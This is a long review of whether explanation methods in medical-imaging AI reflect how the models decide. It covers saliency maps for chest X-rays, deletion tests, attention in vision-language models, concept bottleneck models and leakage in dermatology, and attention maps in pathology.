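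Some comparisons have been more favorable to saliency maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one measure, the maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as closely as the radiologists' gazes matched each other, which supports the maps' plausibility. But the analysis did not separate diagnoses, and a map that resembles a radiologist's gaze may do little to explain why the model's pneumonia score was high.

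Locating lesions with saliency maps is harder in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network without knowing which model had produced each map. Of these, 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, but none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

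### Invisible changes to the image

If a map explains a score, a large change in the score should come with some change in the map. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues looked for X-rays where this did not hold. They used techniques from adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm searches for tiny changes to pixel values that have a chosen effect on a model. They tested seven saliency methods on two networks that detected five findings, including fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

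In one experiment, the algorithm changed the prediction while keeping the saliency map similar. For one patient, the predicted probability of partial lung collapse fell from 67.1 percent to 2 percent, though the X-ray looked the same and the highlighted regions were similar. Across the test set, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, so the networks now almost always ranked healthy patients above sick ones. The average similarity between old and new maps was still at least 0.76.

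In the other experiment, the algorithm shifted the saliency maps toward a square in the top right corner while keeping the predictions steady. The AUC stayed at 0.88. Grad-CAM was the most resistant, with a similarity to the target of 0.65, compared with at least 0.82 for the other methods.

The team also used its own models to alter X-rays, then tested them on a commercial prototype whose inner workings it couldn't see. The prototype's average AUC dropped by 8.6 percent, but its heat maps stayed almost the same (similarity above 0.88). So the problem isn't confined to networks that researchers train for their own experiments.

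The way Grad-CAM makes its maps may partly explain why a map can hardly change when the model's score for a diagnosis falls sharply. The score can fall because evidence against the diagnosis grows, but Grad-CAM sets that evidence to zero. It can also fall because positive evidence shrinks evenly across the map, but that change disappears when software rescales the colors.

Zhang and colleagues had two radiologists pick out the altered X-ray in 270 pairs of original and altered images. One was right in 23.3 percent of pairs and the other in 44.8 percent, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the changes are difficult to spot. The lower figure is odd, because guessing would give about 50 percent. That radiologist must either have declined to answer often or have seen a difference and consistently misjudged which image was altered.

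An algorithm has to search for such images, so no hospital would produce them by accident. The experiments therefore show what can happen to a map in the worst case, but give little evidence of how often it happens in routine use. They do show that a map can stay steady while the prediction changes. In the team's supplementary results, several methods could agree with each other and still misrepresent the prediction, so agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right.

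### Deleting what the map marks

Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. A deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with those ranked highest on the map, and plots the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. Confidence should then rise early, giving a large area under the curve.

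Akter and colleagues used these measures, among others, in October 2026 and found that a training objective which improved localization on brain tumors had no consistent effect on faithfulness. The results differed across the three tumor types. The new objective improved the insertion score for gliomas, from 0.81 to 0.92, but worsened it for meningiomas, from 0.96 to 0.90. On the deletion test, meningiomas improved from 0.69 to 0.41, even though the average over all tumors got worse. Reporting just one of these figures could have made the new model look clearly better or clearly worse.

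Pituitary tumors gave the strangest results. The original classifier identified about 95 percent of them correctly, but the map's peak fell inside the tumor only 7 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of the map's total weight lay there. A map with so little overlap would usually be judged bad, yet deleting the regions it marked made the classifier's confidence fall sharply. The area under the deletion curve was 0.07, far better than for the other two tumor types.

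The map may have been right that the classifier relied on something other than the tumor. This is plausible given the dataset, a widely used set of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Akter and colleagues cite Wallis and Buvat (2022), who found that tumor type can be predicted in this dataset from information outside the tumor, including anatomy and how the slices were selected. A model could therefore reach 95 percent accuracy without learning much about tumors. For example, pituitary tumors grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one might be recognizable even with the tumor hidden.

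But the insertion test, which restores the marked parts first, gave an area of 0.43 for pituitary tumors, the lowest of the three types. Perhaps the classifier stops predicting a pituitary tumor whenever much of the image is missing. If so, almost any map would do well on deletion and badly on insertion. Deleting parts of the image in random order would help show whether this is the case, but Akter and colleagues don't report doing so.

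### Testing the faithfulness tests

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen did include a random order in their September 2026 study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, and compared maps from seven methods on 116 test samples. They also varied how they removed a patch, painting it black or white, filling it with the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which makes the transformer skip it.

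The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for a random order. Lower is better.

| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

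With black patches, the best methods were barely distinguishable from deleting at random, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps from all three methods were clearly better than random. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the model's confidence probably fell because the input was so unusual, regardless of where the patches were. A developer who tested only with black patches might have concluded that all the maps were worthless.

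The study concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the tester removes patches, but the table supports a milder claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods every time, and only their order changed, by differences well within the margin of error. The gap between them and random deletion, however, changed substantially. HiResCAM was designed to produce more faithful maps by replacing Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with cell-by-cell multiplication, but here it scored worse on deletion than Grad-CAM under all four conditions.

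Comparing different families of maps can also mislead, because Grad-CAM explains the score for a particular diagnosis, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every diagnosis. When the team removed this advantage by averaging Grad-CAM over the three possible diagnoses, its area under attention masking (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Findings that Grad-CAM is more faithful than attention may partly reflect this difference.

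The classifier in this study was right only 57 percent of the time, so the ranking might differ for a more accurate model. But established methods have done poorly against a random baseline elsewhere too. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used the same brain tumor slices as Akter and colleagues, along with chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic. It started from blurred images and restored the pixels that each method had marked. In some cases, random masks did better than the established methods.

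### Attention in vision-language models

A vision-language model assigns attention weights to pieces of the image as it writes its answer, and software can display these weights as a heat map. This again raises the question of whether the map shows what the model used. Attention models that process whole pathology slides work differently and need separate tests.

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan published *Attention Without Grounding*, which compares attention with the results of occlusion. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with gray, and recorded how much this weakened the model's preference for its original answer. The results formed a second map, which they compared with the attention map using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are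 opposite.

| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 |

In MedGemma, a medical model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one, patches with more attention mattered slightly less to the answer. The result for LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, was positive, but it isn't a success because the model gave the same answer 99.1 percent of the time when it received only the question text. Covering patches therefore hardly affected its answers, and even a faithful map would have had almost no influence from the image to show.

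The team also measured how well attention matched radiologists' boxes, using controls that many localization studies lack. The original MedGemma's attention covered 3.7 percent of the true box, less than it covered of any control box. It covered 4.2 percent of a shifted box, 5.2 percent of a box moved far away, and 4.8 percent of a box of random size.

About 15 percent of the occlusion maps' weight fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 9 percent for attention. MedGemma was therefore using the diseased area more than its attention map suggested, so the attention map made the model look worse than it was. The usual concern with unfaithful maps is that they make a bad model look good.

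Other explanation methods also failed the test. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried five besides attention on MedGemma, including integrated gradients, and none tracked the occlusion results. The correlations for integrated gradients were between −0.21 and −0.28, this time measured against the size of the change in either direction.

The protocol is not so strict that nothing can pass its localization test. Two ordinary classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, served as controls, and the Grad-CAM maps for both located the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did on every measure.

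The classifier control provides weaker evidence of faithfulness than the paper's summary implies, because the paper reports no correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion for either classifier. The evidence comes from an insertion test on the DenseNet, which scored 0.690 with the map's ranking and 0.666 with a random one. That difference of 0.024 is statistically solid but very small, and the paper dismisses effects of up to the same size in the vision-language models. The classifiers also did not win every localization test by a wide margin. One of them placed its peak inside the outline in 37.5 percent of cases, while the best method for the MedGemma models did so in 44 to 51 percent. The study is good evidence that attention in these models is unfaithful, but only modest evidence that Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier is faithful.

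The correlations are also weak, and their sign depends on the data. On a second set of X-rays, from Vietnam, they were slightly positive for all three versions of MedGemma, at 0.05 to 0.06. Attention therefore does not consistently point away from the evidence, but it has little relation to it, which is a problem when attention is displayed as an explanation.

Gray patches raise the same concern as the black ones in the breast MRI study. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, so the choice of gray is unlikely to explain the lack of one. Because only one patch is covered at a time, a model can still detect a disease that is visible in several patches, and the occlusion map may underrate them all. The map can also miss signs smaller than a patch. The models had only three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

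A poor attention map also doesn't prove that a model ignores the disease. CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a map, so the team tested it without one. They covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. On the Vietnamese X-rays, covering the box had a much larger effect, so the model apparently relied on the marked disease. On a Spanish collection, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

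## Do concept-based explanations in dermatology reflect how the model decides?

A dermatologist looking at a heat map has to guess which feature of a mole mattered, since the color, the border and a stray hair may all lie under the same red patch. A concept-based explanation names the feature, so the dermatologist can check whether it is there. But a feature that is present may still have had little influence on the model's diagnosis. Even models built to diagnose only from named features often pass other information to the diagnosis step along with those features.

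### Why dermatology suits concepts

Dermatologists already diagnose with named features. *ViConEx-Med* (2025) describes the ABCDE rule, in which a doctor scores a mole's asymmetry, border, color, diameter and evolution, then adds up the scores to decide whether it might be a melanoma. The seven-point checklist similarly scores features visible through a skin magnifier, such as an atypical pigment network. Other skin diseases have a standard vocabulary too. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) gives the example of an "ulcerated erythematous nodule", a red lump with a broken surface, which might be a skin cancer.

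Developers can therefore take their concepts from a textbook, but some criteria don't transfer well to a photograph. A single picture can't show whether a mole has changed, and it shows the mole's diameter only if it includes something for scale.

### Finding a concept inside a finished model

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) looks for a concept in a model that nobody designed to use it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method. For a melanoma classifier and the concept "blue-white veil", it would work like this:

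1. Collect photographs that show a blue-white veil and a set of random photographs for comparison.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record the activations in one layer. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing toward the veil photographs, is the concept activation vector.
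4. For each melanoma photograph, calculate whether the melanoma score rises or falls when the activations move a tiny step along the arrow.
5. Report the share of melanoma photographs for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the arrow is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph, the melanoma score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second. Along the arrow, it changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. This result is positive, so the photograph counts toward the concept. If 70 of 100 melanoma photographs have a positive result, the TCAV score is 0.7. A photograph with a result of 0.001 would count as much as this one. The TCAV score also describes the whole class, so it can't explain one patient's diagnosis.

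Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV reflects what a network relies on, using networks for which they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The word always matched the picture in some training sets and often didn't in others. They then tested each network on pictures without words to see whether it had relied on the picture or the word, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged two of the networks from saliency maps, they correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

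The method also gave a useful clue to why a model that graded diabetic eye disease often overgraded mild cases. It showed that, for the mildest grade, the model was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with the next grade up. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

TCAV's main weakness is that whoever chooses the photographs also names the concept. Even a random set of photographs produces an arrow, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different comparison photographs, and discard the concept unless its average score differs reliably from 0.5. This tests stability, but a stable arrow can still have the wrong name. If most of the veil photographs happen to show melanomas, the arrow may point toward melanoma in general, and the veil would then appear influential in all 500 runs. Using melanomas without a veil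 as the comparison would make this less likely.

### Making the model diagnose from concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first scores each concept from the image, for instance 0.9 for an irregular border and 0.2 for a blue-white veil. The second calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. If a dermatologist sees no irregular border, she can change the 0.9 to 0, and the second stage will recalculate the diagnosis.

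*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compared three ways to train these models. In independent training, the second stage learns from the concept labels that experts assigned. In sequential training, it learns from the concept scores that the trained first stage produces. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a setting determines how much weight training gives to the concepts relative to the final answer.

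The team tested these models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The joint model's typical error was 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with radiologists' labels cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often doctors would make the right corrections.

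These corrections also test whether the second stage is faithful, because they change the stated reason and show whether the answer changes with it. One joint model, which had learned mainly to predict the grade, failed this test. Its error rose slightly when the team gave it the true concepts.

Concepts can also make a model less dependent on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained models on bird photographs in which each species had its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the concept models. They caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

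### How a concept score can hide a diagnosis

Suppose a model scores one mole 0.51 for an irregular pigment network and another 0.49. A dermatologist would read both scores as "uncertain". But the second stage can subtract 0.5 and multiply by 1,000, which gives +10 and −10. The usual conversion to a probability then gives one patient a melanoma risk above 99.99 percent and the other a risk below 0.01 percent.

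The first stage might have learned to give melanomas a "pigment network" score just above 0.5 and harmless moles a score just below, whatever their pigment networks look like. Small differences in that score would then convey the diagnosis. Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. The dermatologist can't tell where that information came from, and it could even come from a ruler beside the mole.

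*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage on the knee X-rays by allowing each model only one concept. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the single score must have carried much more information than the concept it was named after.

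Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves even without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used sequential training, in which the first stage is trained on the concepts without the final task. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The model was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because the second stage used what a digit's resemblance to a 4 reveals about its shape.

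Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct label depended on three concepts, but the model had labels for only two. The true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded the third.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied several datasets, including one of skin lesions they call HAM10K. They measured leakage, which is how much more a model's concept scores reveal about the diagnosis than the true concepts do. Across the skin models, leakage correlated with how the models responded to corrections (r = 0.49), though this was the weakest correlation among the eight datasets. An older leakage measure had almost no correlation with those responses (r = −0.06). When the team removed some concepts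 from five datasets, including the skin lesions, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no and train the second stage independently, using only the experts' labels. In the pigment network example, 0.51 would become "present" and 0.49 "absent". Either label could still be wrong, but the dermatologist would see exactly what the second stage used and could dispute it. The second stage also couldn't have learned to use extra information encoded in the first stage's scores, because it wouldn't have been trained on them. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in models of this kind. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because enough yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can together describe an image in some detail.

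Independent training can reduce accuracy. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, it made little difference on knee X-rays, but on bird photos its error rate was 24.0 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for joint training and 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

Other remedies keep the graded scores, which can express real uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to preserve that uncertainty while reducing leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a training objective that makes each internal value predictable from its own concept, which limits the other information it can carry. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much more the graded scores reveal about the answer than yes-or-no scores do, and uses decision trees to inspect that extra information.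 Giving the concepts more weight in joint training also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that some always remained.

Developers can also test for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each training image the concept labels of another image and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that still predicts well must be using information other than the concepts. In this test and a second one, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the model's scores for them predict the answer better than the true concept labels do.

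*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. Given only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model designed not to leak was right 47.6 percent of the time. A model that also had 500 unlabeled values was right 73.3 percent of the time, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's.

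Leaky models often perform badly when their concepts are corrected, but Espinosa Zarlenga largely fixed this by also training the model to answer correctly when given the true concepts. The leaky model then performed better under correction than the non-leaky one. The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts.

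This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections, but it is a weaker defense of the explanation. The 500 unlabeled values probably account for most of the 26-percentage-point gain, and a list of concepts would include none of them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and considers them useful anyway. A dermatologist deciding whether to cut out a mole would at least want to know how much of the score came from outside the list. Because the second stage in this experiment was a weighted sum, software could calculate and display that share.

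### SkinCon and the trouble with labels

Concept models need images with concept labels, and for years the public dermatology images with such labels covered mainly melanoma. SkinCon added labeled images of skin disease in general. One dermatologist labeled 3,230 photographs from online atlases and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and a wide range of skin tones. The dermatologist chose from a list of 48 terms, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer".

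Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 of the atlas images and agreed with 97.6 percent of the marked concepts. That dermatologist could see the existing labels, which makes agreement more likely, and judged only the concepts the first had marked. In the other check, two dermatologists labeled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94 percent of the time.

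The 94 percent agreement may mostly reflect concepts that are absent. The DDI images have an average of about 2.5 concepts each, so a person who marked nothing would agree with about 95 percent of the yes-or-no entries. The paper doesn't state whether it counted agreement on absent concepts. If it did, we can learn almost nothing from the figure about how often dermatologists agree that a feature is present.

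Dermatologists will inevitably disagree on some labels. A macule is a flat lesion under one centimeter and a patch is a larger one, but Daneshjou and colleagues note that judging size from a photograph is subjective. A model trained on one dermatologist's labels may learn that person's labeling habits.

The team also used SkinCon to convert DeepDerm, an existing classifier for malignant lesions, into a concept bottleneck model. They fitted a concept activation vector for each of the 22 concepts with at least 50 atlas images, and used each photograph's position along those vectors as its concept scores. A new final layer then predicted malignancy from the scores. The table gives the AUC on the DDI images by Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

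| | All images | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepDerm | 0.595 | 0.649 | 0.632 | 0.528 |
| With concept bottleneck | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.727 | 0.542 |

The bottleneck didn't reduce overall accuracy, and the result for types III and IV improved considerably. But neither version was much better than guessing on brown and black skin. The overall improvement may not come from the concepts, because the team trained the new final layer on 2,787 additional images. A fair comparison would retrain DeepDerm's ordinary final layer on the same images, but the paper doesn't report one.

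Most of the concept weights look reasonable. Ulcers, visible small blood vessels and black color counted toward cancer. But scars counted against it, which Daneshjou and colleagues flag as a problem because skin cancers can return near the scar left by an earlier removal.

The weights are sensible, but the label counts give a reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful. The paper lists weights for nine of the 22 concepts. The dermatologist marked any of those nine in at most 140 of the 656 DDI images, and marked an ulcer, the concept with the largest weight, in only 13. For images with none of the nine, the model must have relied on concepts missing from the published list or on graded scores for features the dermatologist hadn't marked. Relying on those scores could be leakage, although a graded score might also reflect a faint version of a feature. SkinCon provides evidence on concept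 labels and diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't test for leakage or study clinicians using the explanations.

### Missing concepts

Even a complete set of perfect concept labels would not separate every disease, because some diseases share the same description and no model can distinguish them using the description alone. *DermKG* (2026), which studies the step from concepts to diagnosis without using images, found that these shared descriptions strictly limit how well concepts can identify a particular disease, but have much less effect on identifying broader categories of disease.

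This limit could also help expose leakage. If a model supposedly uses only the listed concepts but identifies diseases more accurately than those concepts allow, it must be using other information. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned the same way when they compared their one-concept models with the true value of that concept.

### Labeling concepts automatically

MONET, a model from the University of Washington and Stanford, avoids slow hand labeling. It connects images of skin disease to medical terms, as Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) explains. Its developers trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models from unimodal dermatology*. Training gives an image and its matching text similar numerical codes. Software can then score a photograph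 for "ulcer" by measuring how close its code is to the code for that word, so nobody has to label ulcers first.

The evidence for MONET mainly concerns how accurately it identifies concepts. Its Hugging Face page, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, reports that board-certified dermatologists verified its labels and that it was competitive with models trained on hand-labeled concepts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, says it surpassed those models, but the developers' own wording is safer to rely on.

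MONET's scores describe a photograph, so they can't explain how a separate diagnostic model reached its answer. A developer can still use them in an audit, for example to find photographs with ulcers and check the model's accuracy on them. If a developer builds a bottleneck model from the scores, leakage is again a concern because the scores are graded. The scores might also reflect associations in the literature. If ulcers often appear in articles about cancer, a cancer without an ulcer might score higher for "ulcer" than it should.

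Some automatic methods choose the concepts as well as scoring them, and the results can be strange. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows explanations that three other methods produced for skin lesions. One predicted melanoma mainly because of the concept "cancer", which just restates the diagnosis. Another predicted melanoma with "magnesium" as its leading concept. The third classified a lesion as vascular largely because of "NOT dryness or scaling" and "NOT hair follicles". The paper proposes a competing method, so these examples may not be typical. Even if the listed contributions are exactly the numbers the second stage added up, and so are faithful to its arithmetic, a dermatologist cannot learn from a label such as "magnesium" what the model detected.

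### Does the concept come from the right part of the image?

Even a bottleneck without leakage could detect its concepts from the wrong part of the image. A model might score "irregular border" from the color of the surrounding skin if the two usually occur together. Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for individual concepts in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This is weak evidence because saliency maps can be wrong, and they acknowledge that existing methods may not suit concept models.

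Better training data may help. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that concept models can learn to use the right parts of an image if the labels are accurate and the concepts don't always appear together. The second condition is hard to meet in dermatology, where many diseases produce several features at once.

Newer models are designed to show where each concept appears in the image. *ViConEx-Med* adds a visual explanation for each concept, and *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lets users check a concept against the image regions that activated it. A dermatologist could then notice that the region highlighted for "irregular border" is a hair. These displays help users check whether a concept is localized correctly, but not whether the explanation is faithful to how the model decides.

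Vision-language models write the concepts out in sentences. *DermoGPT* (2026) introduces one for dermatology, along with a benchmark built from public skin datasets. The benchmark scores the model's description of the lesion and its written reasoning, and measures whether the diagnosis is consistent with both. This measure can catch defective reports, such as one that describes a harmless mole and concludes "melanoma", but a model that predicted melanoma first and then described its textbook features would also be consistent. A developer could test for this by editing one feature out of the photograph and checking whether the description and the diagnosis change together.

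## What do attention maps in pathology show?

An attention map shows how much weight a model gave each part of a tissue slide, but not whether that part counted for or against the diagnosis. The reddest area on the map can be tissue that lowered the cancer score. When researchers tested attention maps by removing parts of the slide, the maps often did little better than random ones. Other explanation methods did better, yet new papers still present attention maps as evidence that a model relies on the right tissue.

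### Thousands of patches and one label

A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, but its only label may be "cancer" or "no cancer". Multiple-instance learning can train a model on such labels, which spares pathologists the time-consuming work of outlining every tumor. It treats the tiles cut from a slide, usually called patches, as a bag with a single label. A bag often holds more than 10,000 patches, and the model has to learn which ones matter.

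Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed what became the standard method. A network first turns each patch k into a list of numbers, hₖ. The model then makes three calculations:

- Raw score of each patch: sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)
- Attention weight: aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
- Summary of the slide: z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The model learns V and w during training. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so z is a weighted average of all the patches. If two patches have raw scores of 0.85 and 0, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A final layer calculates the diagnosis from z, and the attention map displays the weights.

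CLAM, a widely used version that Lu, Williamson and colleagues published in 2021, adds a step that clusters patches. It needs only slide-level labels, and its developers described it as interpretable.

Ilse and colleagues made the fairly modest claim that high attention weights should "ideally" go to the patches that make a slide positive, and they called attention a proxy for patch-level scores. Their main evidence from tissue was a visual comparison on colon images, in which the highlighted patches largely matched the cells that experts had labeled. But this was an easy case because, unlike in many diagnoses, a single cell of a certain type was enough to make an image positive, so by definition no patch could be evidence against the label.

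### When the map highlights the wrong patch

Suppose a slide has only two patches, and the model calls the slide positive if its score is above zero. The final layer would score patch A alone at −1 and patch B alone at +4.

| | Attention | Score on its own | Contribution (attention × score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Patch B | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | +0.5 |

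The model classifies the slide as positive because of patch B, but the attention map marks patch A as most important. Deleting patch A raises B's attention to 1 and the score from 0.5 to 4, so the model becomes more confident in its diagnosis.

A real model could behave like this for good reason. *Additive MIL*, a 2022 paper by Javed, Juyal and colleagues at the company PathAI, gives the example of benign tissue that resembles cancer. A model may need to give such tissue high attention to rule out cancer. A pathologist who sees the tissue in red will probably conclude that the model mistook it for cancer.

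Javed and colleagues also point out that when a model chooses among several diagnoses, a single attention map can't show which one a patch supported. The map also doesn't show how the final layer combines patches, and two patches with moderate weights might together settle the diagnosis. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that a patch with low attention can still contribute substantially, as patch B does.

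### Giving each patch a plus or minus sign

In the two-patch example, the final layer only multiplies and adds, so software can fix the problem by coloring the patches according to the last column of the table instead of the first. Many models have a more complicated final stage, in which the patches' contributions are harder to separate.

Additive multiple-instance learning changes the model so that each patch of the slide has a signed contribution to each possible diagnosis, and these contributions sum exactly to the model's output. A standard model adds up the weighted patches and then calculates a score from the total, whereas an additive model calculates a score for each weighted patch and then adds up the scores.

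Javed and colleagues also prove that these contributions are proportional to Shapley values, which come from game theory and average the difference a patch makes across all possible combinations of the other patches. This holds only if the attention weights stay fixed when a patch is left out, but in the example, deleting A gives B more weight. The map correctly divides up the score the model gave, but it doesn't necessarily show what the model would do without a patch.

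Javed and colleagues tested additive models on lung and kidney cancer types and on breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of standard attention models, and maps that agreed better with an expert pathologist's annotations. This agreement is evidence of localization, while the case for faithfulness comes from the model's design.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the final score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. In the two-patch example, LRP would give −0.7 for A and +1.2 for B. A cruder method, "Single", runs the model on each patch alone and uses the result as that patch's score. It would give −1 for A and +4 for B, so it also ranks B above A.

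### How attention compared in tests

Hense and colleagues first tested the methods on problems with known answers. In one, each bag contained images of handwritten digits. The digits 4, 6 and 8 counted toward a positive label, and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. The team scored how well each method separated supporting digits from opposing ones. A perfect score was 1, and guessing would score 0.42. On a standard attention model, attention scored 0.45, Single 0.89 and LRP 0.91.

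The additive model's signed scores reached 0.68, compared with 0.48 for its attention weights. But the model was less accurate than the standard model, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.97. In a harder puzzle, where a digit mattered only if its neighbor in the number sequence was also present, the additive model's AUC was 0.77 and the standard model's was 0.88. The claim that additive models lose no accuracy may therefore hold for identifying common cancer types but not when the answer depends on combinations of patches.

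Hense and colleagues ran deletion tests on real slides, removing the highest-ranked patches first. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for the standard attention model, where a lower area is better.

| Task | Random order | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
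| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention was reasonably competitive at finding cancer in lymph nodes, the task most like the colon experiment. For HPV, a virus that causes some head and neck cancers, it was close to random. The test included only slides that the model had classified correctly, so it didn't measure how good the maps are when the model is wrong. The study also left out additive models, because their maps explain a different model.

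In March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues extended the test to newer models. They used ten datasets, three designs for combining patches, and features from two recent foundation models, UNI2 and Virchow2, for a total of 60 settings. They removed patches from the top of each ranking in one run and from the bottom in another. A faithful map should produce a large gap between the two curves.

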